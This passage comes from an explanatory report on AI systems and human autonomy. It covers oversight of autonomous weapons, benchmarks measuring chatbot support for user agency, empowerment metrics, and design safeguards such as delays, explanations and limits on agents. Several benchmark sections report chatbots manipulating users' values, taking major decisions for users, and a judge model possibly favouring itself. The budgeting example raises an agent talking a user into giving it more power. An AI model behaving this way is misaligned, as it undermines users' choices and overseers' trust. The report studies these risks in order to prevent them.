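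A group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss diplomat who presided called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but decisions require consensus, so a large majority isn't enough.

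### What changes the answer

Liu and Xu propose matching human authority to risk. AI could decide routine matters alone, people would supervise moderate-risk decisions, and AI would only assist in high-risk cases such as surgery and weapons. This is a sensible starting point, but severity isn't the only feature that matters. The defibrillator's decisions are as serious as any, yet waiting for a person would defeat its purpose.

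| System | Can people undo a mistake? | Time for a person to decide | Did those at risk agree? | Would a person do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated eye screening | Often, at a later test | Days | Yes | A specialist might, if the patient saw one |
| Implanted defibrillator | Not if it fails to act | Seconds | Yes | No |
| Driverless taxi | Not after a serious injury | Seconds or less | Passengers did, pedestrians didn't | Probably not, on average |
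| Tank's rocket interceptor | Not if debris kills a bystander | Less than a second | Bystanders didn't | No |
| Drone that selects people to attack | No | Often minutes or longer | No | Nobody has shown otherwise |

It is easier to accept a machine acting alone when its mistakes can be reversed, but only if someone notices them in time. Lack of time can also be a reason to leave people out, since a person who has two seconds to review a decision contributes little. That reason depends on whether the deadline is unavoidable, as it is when someone's heart stops, or chosen, as it often is when a company wants instant decisions.

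Consent can justify risks that would otherwise be unacceptable, so a patient may choose a device that sometimes shocks her by mistake. Pedestrians have not agreed to the risks from either driverless taxis or human drivers, so public rules have to substitute for their consent. A lower injury rate is a good reason for those rules to allow the taxis.

A machine should be compared with people as they actually perform, including when they are tired, and with a person and a machine working together. The comparison should also cover who gets hurt. If a taxi service halved injuries overall but hit more wheelchair users, those users would have a strong complaint.

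## Can a system's effect on human autonomy be measured?

No company can report its products' effect on human autonomy the way Waymo can report how many injuries its taxis cause per million miles. Carina Prunkl contrasts autonomy with fairness, which developers can measure once they have chosen a definition. Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about which definition of fairness mattered for COMPAS, but each could support its case with numbers. Prunkl finds no measure of autonomy that designers could use to judge whether one version of a product is better than another.

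Researchers have tried to measure a system's effect on human autonomy by asking people how free they feel, testing how AI models treat users, and calculating how much a person can influence what happens next.

### Asking people how free they feel

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, holds that people need autonomy, competence and a sense of connection to others. It defines autonomy as acting willingly and in line with one's own goals and values. Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018), in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, stress that this differs from being in control, because people may willingly give control up. For example, someone who gladly leaves her taxes to an accountant would score well on autonomy.

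Psychologists have questionnaires for measuring autonomy, but a single question about an app could miss much of its effect. Peters and colleagues therefore built a model called METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience), which separates six levels. For a fitness tracker, the first is adoption, meaning whether the user wanted the tracker or her employer pushed her into it. The next three are the interface, the task of counting steps, and exercise, the behaviour the tracker is supposed to support. The last two are her life as a whole and the effects on society, including people who don't use the product. The model pairs each level with its own questionnaires or surveys.

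The levels matter because a product can do well on one and badly on another. Calvo, Peters and colleagues, in *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems*, give the example of a game that makes players feel free while they play but crowds out their work and families. They also cite Kerner and Goodyear's eight-week study of fitness trackers, which found that wearers' autonomous motivation fell. Focus groups suggested that the trackers had at first motivated people through competition and guilt, which a survey about the tracker's buttons would not have revealed.

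There is still little evidence for METUX. *Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education* (Jeno, Diseth and Grytnes, 2021) surveyed 426 students about digital learning tools. As the model predicts, students who felt autonomous when using a tool's interface also tended to feel autonomous in the tasks they did with it. But the students were surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether one feeling caused the other, and the researchers say the questionnaire needs more validation.

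More seriously, people can feel freer while losing control. Suppose the bank from the earlier example cuts the savings plans in its app from eight to two without telling anyone. New customers find the choice easier, and their average rating of how freely they chose rises from 5 to 6 out of 7. Ines doesn't know about the other six plans, so her rating can't reflect their removal, even if one of them would have suited her best.

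Calvo and colleagues make a similar argument about YouTube. A viewer who doesn't know that the recommender is showing her a biased selection is likely to feel highly autonomous while watching. They did not test this experimentally, but it is consistent with the favourable ratings that users gave to potentially disempowering chats with Claude, and with the greater autonomy that the business students expected when an algorithm tracked them. Calvo and colleagues' working definition of autonomy requires an absence of deception as well as a feeling of willingness, and users can't report a deception they haven't noticed, even though they can report feeling pressured.

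People can also feel less in control than they are. Peters and colleagues describe someone who sees all her appointments on one colourful screen and feels less in control of her time, although she now has a better view of it.

Self-reports are still the most direct way to detect some losses of autonomy. If many users of an app say "I use it more than I'd like to", that is good evidence of a problem that a log of their clicks might not show.

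### Testing how models treat people

Developers can test a model before anyone uses it. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment, and tests six ways a chatbot might support it.

For each one, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, using the researchers' instructions and examples. GPT-4.1 then rated the messages, and the researchers kept the 2,000 it rated highest. To avoid near-duplicates, they sorted these into 500 clusters of similar messages and used one from each.

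Another OpenAI model, o3, scored the replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost some for each fault. In one test, a statistics student asked for help with a puzzling result but didn't want a direct explanation. One chatbot asked her what the statistic measures, suggested a small experiment and kept all ten points. Another explained the result. It lost seven points for giving the answer, five for a method that required no thought from her, four for asking no guiding questions and two for not helping her apply the idea later. The deductions totaled 18, so it scored zero.

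The table gives average scores for 25 models, as percentages.

| Behaviour | What the user does in the test | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with money or other usual benefits | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 40% |
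| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33% |

No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation (25%, compared with 56% for Meta's). On important decisions, o3 scored 49% and GPT-4.1 Mini scored 2%. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 asked clarifying questions far more often than most older models did, but Anthropic's scores on social boundaries fell from about 90% for several Claude 3.5 models to 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.

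To check whether o3 was a reliable judge of AI models' replies, Sturgeon and colleagues had three other models repeat most of the scoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.72 to 0.80. All the judges ranked the tested models in much the same order, which makes it less worrying that o3 was scoring its own replies as well as those of other models. The team also asked 468 people to assess 900 replies. o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32.

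So the judge is fairly consistent, and its judgements are closer to the average person's than most people's are. But the models and the people all applied criteria that the researchers wrote, and agreement about whether a reply meets a criterion doesn't show that the criterion is right. An experienced user may prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question. A user who asks the chatbot to choose between two jobs, having thought about it, may be delegating freely, as Sarah does with her groceries, yet the test penalises a chatbot that makes the choice. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that such criteria are disputed and warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

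Each of these tests also consists of a single message and reply. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that uses conversations of up to six turns, in which a simulated user keeps pressing the model. It covers 809 behaviours from 26 benchmarks, including 40 from HumanAgencyBench, and the team ran it on ten models from 2026. For agency and purpose, the models showed the desirable behaviours in 56% of conversations and avoided the undesirable ones in 44%. For learning, the figures were 46% and 16%.

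Longer conversations can reveal failures that a single reply would not. One simulated user was deciding between a secure but stagnant job and an offer in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra began by offering a way to compare them. When the user grew frustrated and demanded an answer, it wrote "Turn down this offer". When the user challenged this, it said it had been too certain and returned to the trade-offs. Someone who read only the first and last replies would think the model had left the decision to the user.

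ImpactBench's scoring also has weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the conversations and was also one of the ten contestants, finishing second on desirable behaviours. A judge from another company would have helped check for favouritism, which Luna's ranking alone doesn't prove. When Luna judged the same 240 conversations three times, it gave the same verdict each time for 82.5% of them. In cases that several outside experts reviewed, it agreed with the majority 83% of the time. The experts disagreed most about whether a chatbot had supported learning, which was also among the areas where HumanAgencyBench's judges differed most. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the concept of supporting learning rather than from the judge.

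Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also point out that their conversations are stress tests, so the failure rates don't measure how often these failures happen in ordinary use. A pass also doesn't show that anyone becomes more autonomous. A chatbot could encourage a student in every reply to think for herself, and she could ignore it and keep asking for the essay.

### Calculating what a person can bring about

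Mathematical measures avoid both users' feelings and judges' opinions. The best known is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It is the maximum amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens next:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here s is the person's present situation, A is her action, and S′ is the situation that follows. The mutual information, I(A; S′), is how much knowing her action reduces our uncertainty about the result, measured in bits. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. The term p(a) is the probability that she takes each action. The maximum is the highest value that any set of these probabilities gives, so empowerment measures how much influence she could have, whatever she actually does.

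The mutual information equals the uncertainty about the result, H(S′), minus the uncertainty that remains once we know her action, H(S′|A). If every action has a fixed result, the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, and then it equals the base-2 logarithm of their number. When Ines can choose any of eight savings plans, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. After the bank cuts the list to two, it is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Customers in that example rated their freedom higher after the cut, although their empowerment had fallen by two-thirds.

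Extra buttons don't raise the score if they lead to the same plans, and unreliable buttons lower it. If the app signed Ines up for the wrong one of the two plans one time in ten, her empowerment would be about 0.53 bits.

Several teams have tried to train assistants to increase a user's empowerment. This approach is attractive because the assistant can leave the user able to do more without guessing what she wants. *AvE* (2020) applied the idea to helping people but noted that existing methods of estimating empowerment took too much computation for this kind of training. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a version called effective empowerment, which measures how much information a person's actions carry about future states while she works with the assistant.

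Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to software that suggests code. They reasoned that a programmer typing routine code has little influence, because what comes next is easy to predict, so an assistant should write that part and stop when she reaches a real decision. To train one, they took human-written programs, picked a starting point in each, and used a language model to estimate how predictable the following text was. Suppose the next three pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.77. If the fourth has a probability of 0.3, the product drops to 0.23. With a cut-off of 0.5, the assistant would learn to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

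In simulations, another language model, playing the programmer, solved difficult problems almost three times as often with this assistant as with one with ordinary fine-tuning. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred the new assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them 31% more often and deleted less of what they had accepted.

These are good results for a coding tool, but the human study measured preferences and accepted code, not how much control people had over their programs. The method also assumes that predictable text involves no decision. If a programmer wants to store dates in an unusual way where most people's code looks the same, the assistant may fill in the usual version before she gets to it.

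A more basic flaw of empowerment is that it counts every kind of influence equally. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with three moves and four goals she might have. One assistant lets her flip one of seven switches, or none, at each move. The switches have nothing to do with her goals, but her empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. Another assistant freezes the switches but lets her reach whichever of the four goals she wants, and her empowerment is only 3.7 bits. An assistant trained to maximise empowerment would give her the switches. In a banking app, such an assistant might let customers rearrange every screen but not close their accounts.

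They compare this with a measure by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, which starts from a list of goals and estimates how likely the person would be to reach each one if she tried. Every probability is zero with the useless switches and one with the helpful assistant. This measure comes much closer to what people mean by having control, but someone has to write the list. A bank that left "close my account" off the list would get a better score than it deserved.

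Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also suggest a calculation that companies could make from their records, comparing how often people reach the goal they are pursuing with how often they would reach one by chance. Suppose there are ten possible goals and an average session happens to satisfy two of them, so the chance rate is 20%. If people get what they came for in 70% of sessions, their efforts are making a difference. If that figure fell towards 20% over several years, the company would have evidence that users were losing influence, even if no single update had seemed important. However, the calculation requires knowing what each person was trying to do, which a log of clicks rarely records.

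None of these calculations would detect manipulation, because they measure agency and not authenticity. The late-night message about people who regret not saving affects which plan Ines chooses, but all eight plans remain available, so she still scores 3 bits. A measure based on reaching goals would not detect it either, because she could reach any of them, including the one the bank talked her into.

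### What would a combined assessment need?

Each method misses something different, which is a reason to combine their results. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) does something similar for chatbots that offer emotional support, using a score that rewards helpfulness and support for autonomy and subtracts penalties for coercion and for encouraging dependence. A single score is convenient for training, but it lets enough helpfulness offset some coercion. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) argues for reporting several dimensions separately and comparing each with a baseline. Separate scores seem better for judging a product, because having plenty of options is different from not being manipulated, and an average would hide which one a customer lacked.

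Measuring an AI system's effect on autonomy requires a realistic baseline, because few people choose in ideal conditions without AI. For example, a bank could randomly give some customers an AI assistant for choosing a savings plan and others a plain list of plans in order of cost. Both groups would first write down what they wanted from their savings. Researchers could then count the plans each customer could realistically find and choose, and check some months later whether customers had got what they originally wanted. The researchers would have to treat customers who had changed their minds separately, since changing one's mind is not a failure.

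To test authenticity, researchers would need to ask customers about their choice twice. They would first ask how freely the customers had chosen, then explain how the assistant had selected and timed its messages and ask whether the customers still stood by their decision. This is a practical version of John Christman's test. Suppose 80% of each group said at first that they had chosen freely, but after learning how the list or assistant worked, 75% of those with the plain list and only 40% of those with the assistant still stood by their choice. The difference would be strong evidence of a problem that neither the first survey nor a count of options had revealed.

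It would not be conclusive. The wording of an explanation can sway people, and someone whose plan has lost money may disown her decision for that reason alone. The bank might not know why its software sent a particular message. Researchers would need access to the system's records, and ideally someone other than the bank would write the explanation.

Some effects appear only over time, so an assessment would have to last long enough to show, for example, whether people can still compare savings plans after an AI assistant has done it for them for a year. A simple test is to ask them to choose between two plans without the assistant. For systems that decide about people, such as credit scoring, the assessment would have to include the applicants as well as the staff who use the software.

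Even then, somebody would have to decide what counts as an acceptable result. If an assistant helps most customers reach their goals but leaves a few unable to manage without it, researchers can measure the size of each group, but those measurements don't determine how many dependent customers are too many.

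## Which design choices preserve human choice and control?

If a bank found that customers were following its AI assistant's advice without thinking, it could redesign the assistant to ask for their own choice before showing its advice, or to explain its reasons and flag doubtful cases. The bank could also hold large transfers for a day. All of these measures take users some time, and in experiments some have done little good.

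### Asking for the user's own judgement first

A person who sees an AI's answer first may only look for reasons to agree with it. If she has to commit to her own answer first, she will at least notice when the two disagree. Researchers call designs that make people think before they accept advice "cognitive forcing functions". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of them in an experiment with 199 people. Participants who used these designs relied less on wrong AI suggestions than those who only got explanations. On average, people who enjoy mental effort benefited more from the designs than people who don't.

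*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing can also make people reject good advice. For example, an assistant might be right in 90 of 100 cases. If a forcing design leads the user to correct four of the ten wrong answers but also to replace six right answers with wrong ones, the user ends up with 88 right answers instead of 90.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that came from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

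A recent medical trial also found no overall advantage in having doctors give their assessment before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its analysis with theirs. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they gave their own assessment first, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

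The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it appeared. When doctors gave their diagnoses first, the AI's list included all three of them in 48% of the cases the researchers sampled, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Designers could avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's. The AI alone scored about 87%, so following it usually helped, and the trial provides little evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

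AI agents often show users a plan before starting work, which is another chance to make people think. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompts. The group asked only about assumptions missed the fewest errors, but did not do clearly better than the group with no prompts. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, one analysis found that the assumptions group was less likely to give accurate feedback than the group with no prompts. The paper's conclusion that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" is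 therefore stronger than its results support.

These experiments all score people against a correct answer. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her job, there may be no correct answer. The main reason for the chatbot to ask what she wants before advising her is that its advice could otherwise shape what she wants, and accuracy trials can't measure whether asking first prevents that.

### When do explanations help?

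Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. When people saw only the answer, they accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones. An explanation arguing that the answer was correct raised these figures to 75% and about 58%. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, people accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the one-sided explanation seems to have persuaded people without helping them much to spot mistakes.

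Explanations helped much more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw the AI's explanations answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. They also recovered from its mistakes more often (47.5% versus 27.5%).

The results probably differ because people could check some explanations but not others. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test an argument about it, whereas someone who doesn't know the physics can't tell a sound derivation from a bad one. Links to sources may help for the same reason. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises research in which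 explanations tended to increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

The format also matters for experts. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 radiologists on 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses brought no clear improvement, although doctors are trained to think in such lists. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still gave it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those who got a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was slightly more accurate in that format.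 The advantage remained after one adjustment for this difference but not after another.

In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), neither of two kinds of explanation had a detectable effect on how confident people were in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI.

### Missing signs of failure

A wrong answer from an AI system often looks just like a right one. Other tools can give clearer signs of failure. A person digging can usually see or feel when a spade is about to break, and radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing has spoiled a scan.

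Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that AI tools that give no sign when they fail undermine the autonomy of skilled people who use them to help make decisions. Part of a skill is knowing when to trust a tool and when to stop and think. A doctor who gets no signs of failure can't reliably switch between the two, so she can't tell when her decisions serve her aims. She loses autonomy in diagnosis, even if the rest of her life is unaffected. Over the years she may also lose skill and confidence, which makes her less likely to overrule the software when she should.

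Their second worry is about authenticity. They argue that people can't judge whether a change in their values fits who they are unless they can notice it. A manager who uses software to shortlist job applicants might gradually come to care more about careers without gaps than she would on reflection. The evidence for such shifts is indirect. In an experiment by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. In the experiment with biased writing assistants described earlier, only 10% of people noticed the bias when it matched their own opinion, and 30% when it didn't. Neither study shows a lasting change in anyone's deeper values.

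Buijsman and colleagues suggest giving users "defeaters", information that counts against relying on a particular output. For example, software can warn a doctor that a patient is unlike those in its training data. A defeater can also point to a different conclusion. NarxCare, an American system that scores how likely a patient is to be addicted to opioids, uses the patient's whole history of medicine purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A note that a vet had prescribed some of the medicines would give the doctor a reason to disregard a high score.

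They wrote that there was still little evidence that defeaters work. A trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, comes close to testing the idea. The researchers gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a rating produced by three AI models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

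This is one of the more encouraging results for these measures, especially since an earlier trial by some of the same researchers found that training alone didn't prevent automation bias. But other models may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because they might make the same natural errors themselves. If they do, and the doctor sees a green light, the doctor could become less careful. Some confidence signals also don't help. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw the AI's probabilities scored 47.0%, no better than those who saw only its answers.

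A more thorough solution is to stop using people to correct a machine that does the same task. Buijsman and colleagues cite a Swedish breast-screening study in which one radiologist and an AI system, rather than two radiologists, read the images independently. Either could flag a possible cancer for further checks. This improved detection and saved work, and the radiologist kept practising because she still read every image unaided. Where people and AI have to share a task, as in programming, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without the software.

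To address shifts in values, they propose systems that adapt to each user's values and "positive friction", meaning interruptions that prompt people to reflect. These proposals can conflict. A hiring tool that adapts to a manager's prejudices would give her no reason to reflect on them.

### Delay, undo, exit and appeal

An app called one sec adds a simple form of friction. It makes people wait a few seconds before a social media app opens, then asks whether they still want to use it. In 2023 David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen reported that 280 users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open social media apps over six weeks. A separate experiment suggested that the offer to stop mattered more than a message encouraging people to reflect. The 280 users had installed one sec themselves, so the same pause might only annoy people who hadn't asked for it.

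Delays make the most sense before an AI agent takes steps that are hard to reverse, such as paying a stranger. British banks can hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours when they suspect fraud. The delay gives a customer time to call her daughter and find out that her daughter didn't send the message asking for money. But it also holds up some honest payments, so a tenant could miss a payment deadline.

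Undo requires almost no effort from the user when the agent gets things right, which is its main advantage over approving each step. Designers can often replace an irreversible action with a reversible one, such as archiving emails instead of deleting them, or holding a message for a minute before sending it. But the user has to notice a mistake in time, so undo works best with a short, readable record of what the agent did.

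People should also be able to stop using an AI assistant. Someone who has used one for three years may stay only because it holds her records and knows her habits. She can leave more easily if she can export those records in a format other software can read, and if her existing payments continue when she switches the assistant off.

People usually can't opt out of a system that judges them, so they need a way to appeal. A patient whose NarxCare score is high because of her dog's painkillers needs to know that the score influenced her treatment, and to reach someone who can consider her explanation. That person also needs to be free to act on it. According to Buijsman and colleagues, doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises can be labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences, so a doctor may refuse the patient even if he believes her.

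An appeal that takes six weeks is little use to a driver who can't pay his rent while his account is closed. Suspending the decision during the appeal would protect him, but it could also leave a dangerous driver on the road, so a platform might have to make exceptions for safety. The Robodebt scheme showed that individual appeals aren't enough if the institution doesn't apply what it learns from them to everyone else with the same problem.

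### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang define five levels by the role that the user plays.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked | Makes the plan and directs the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan and can take over any task |
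| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential step | Approves or rejects, and can say in advance which steps need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Makes all the decisions | Reads a log and can switch the agent off |

The paper treats an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. It argues that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as closed test environments. It does not resolve how to keep an approver from approving everything without reading it. Companies can already use the scheme, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts it to classify agents that companies build for themselves, with stricter governance at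 higher levels.

Feng and colleagues also propose certificates in which an independent body states the highest level at which an agent operates. To find the level, testers would run the agent with no help, then gradually add help until it passed. This test could mislead, because an incompetent agent that never asks for help would fail without it and might get a low rating, even though it would act alone in use.

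### An agent that manages a household budget

Suppose Marta lets an agent manage her household's money, including about 60 payments a month. If she had to approve every payment, she would probably soon stop reading the requests, like many of the people who tested Claude Code's permission requests. But without any approvals, she might learn of a mistake only when the rent payment failed. So she sets different limits for different actions.

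The agent sorts her spending, forecasts her balance and moves money between her own accounts without asking. It also pays companies she has paid before, as long as the bill is within 10% of the usual amount. It can spend up to €50 at a time on household supplies, and €200 a month in total. Without the monthly limit, the agent could spend €1,000 by making 20 purchases of €50. These rules cover 52 of the 60 payments.

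The agent proposes the other eight, which include payments to new recipients and unusually large bills. It must also ask before cancelling a subscription or changing her electricity supplier. Each proposal gives the cost, the best reason against it and whether she could reverse it. Payments to new recipients wait 24 hours after she approves them, unless she waives the delay because a bill is due. Once a month, the agent asks what she would cut from the budget before showing her its own suggestions.

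The agent never borrows, invests, closes an account or passes the customer's records to a lender. The bank enforces these bans by not giving the agent access to those functions, which is safer than relying on it to follow an instruction.

Marta can lower any limit immediately by telling the agent. To raise one, she has to use the bank's settings page, and the change takes effect the next day. This makes it harder for the agent to talk her into giving it more power, and a fraudulent email can't trick the agent into raising its own limit. Every six months, any limits she has raised return to their original level unless she renews them. She may find this tedious, but it gives her a reason to check whether she still wants the higher limits.

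This agent's level of autonomy depends on the task. Marta is close to an observer when it sorts her spending, an approver for new payments and a collaborator on the monthly plan. She arranges any loan herself. A certificate that listed a single autonomy level would hide these differences.

If the agent reports her partner Joel's lunches to her, it gives her more control over the budget but reduces his privacy. For a joint account, both should have to agree to any higher limit, and the agent shouldn't show either of them the other's private account.

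### What developers tell their models

AI developers write separate rules for how an assistant talks to people, because limits on access can't determine that. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, and Anthropic in Claude's constitution.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes the February 2025 version, sets out a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines. One part, "Seek the truth together", concerns how models help people think, and heise's *Model Specs* reports that OpenAI wants models to help people make their own decisions. The February 2025 version also instructs models not to steer users towards an agenda of their own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists respect for user freedom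 among the things the Model Spec defines.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. This standard is close to John Christman's account of autonomy.

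The two companies' approaches overlap, but OpenAI puts more emphasis on whose instructions take priority, while Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement. Ranking instructions makes a model's behaviour easier to predict, but it also means that the bank's instructions outrank those of Ines, the customer from earlier, unless one of OpenAI's own rules forbids them. Anthropic lets businesses restrict what Claude does but not turn it against the users it is talking to. Someone still has to decide whether recommending the bank's more expensive savings plan to Ines would count as turning Claude against her.

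Respecting people's choices can also conflict with encouraging them to think independently. If a student asks for a finished essay, a model respects her choice by writing it, but may do more for her reasoning by asking what she thinks. Neither company can settle this with a general rule, because the better response depends on why she wants the essay.

### Do the models comply?

Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution and says it will be open about the differences, for example in the system cards it publishes about its models. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that OpenAI has begun testing how well its models follow the Spec.

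No developer's models did well on every part of HumanAgencyBench, the independent test described earlier. But the test used the researchers' criteria instead of the companies', so it doesn't show whether models follow their developers' published rules. Anthropic's own study of potentially disempowering conversations with Claude can't show this either, because those conversations took place before the January constitution. Published rules let people hold a company to its word, but they are weak evidence of how its models behave.

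Most large companies say even less about this risk. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest, 41 acknowledged discrimination, but only four, all in the information sector, acknowledged the loss of human agency. The researchers estimate that about 0.4% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledge it, although the true share could be as high as 3.1%. Of the 100 largest, 71 reported some action on AI risks, but companies rarely gave enough detail to show which risk an action addressed.

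A company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers that were not publicly listed. Still, large companies' public documents usually don't explain how they protect customers' ability to decide for themselves.

### Is protective design paternalistic?

If Marta wants to pay someone €500 now, software that makes her wait may seem insulting. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, accept that measures to keep people safe often conflict with measures to respect their autonomy. In one of their training exercises, a chatbot user says she is panicking but asks for privacy, and trainees discuss whether the chatbot should alert someone anyway.

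John Stuart Mill discussed a similar problem in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought others may hold him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, they should warn him and let him decide. A short delay before a payment to a new recipient is easy to defend on these grounds. It gives Marta time to check that the recipient is who she thinks, and she can still make the payment if she wants to.

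Friction that people choose for themselves is even easier to defend. Marta set her own limits, and overruling them whenever she is in a hurry would defeat their purpose. But she should be able to change them when she has had time to think.

Refusals need a stronger justification. A chatbot that refuses to help someone write threats to a neighbour is protecting the neighbour, so the refusal isn't paternalistic. But if it refuses to discuss the dangers of climbing a mountain alone because the user might get hurt, it withholds information she needs for a decision that is hers to make. Answering frankly with a warning would respect her more.

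The objection is also right about some kinds of friction. An extra confirmation screen is a small nuisance for most people but a burden for someone who operates a computer by voice. Companies can also use "protection" as an excuse for serving themselves, for example by asking a customer five times whether she wants to cancel. One check is whether leaving a service is at least as easy as joining it.

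A brief delay before an irreversible payment seems a reasonable default if adults can switch it off. Compulsory friction is much harder to justify for everyday private choices, particularly since the experiments show that it often doesn't work.

### Which measure for which concern?

The table also includes measures from earlier sections.

| Concern | Measure | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
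| People accept wrong advice | Warnings on doubtful cases from independent models | Promising: one trial with 72 doctors, using planted errors |
| People accept wrong advice | Asking for their own judgement first | Mixed: it worked in some experiments and failed in others |
| People accept wrong advice | Explanations or sources they can check | Mixed: good results on some tasks, but explanations people can't check may mislead them |
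| Experts lose skill | Separate roles for people and AI, and practice without AI | Limited: separate roles improved cancer screening, but the study did not test skill over time |
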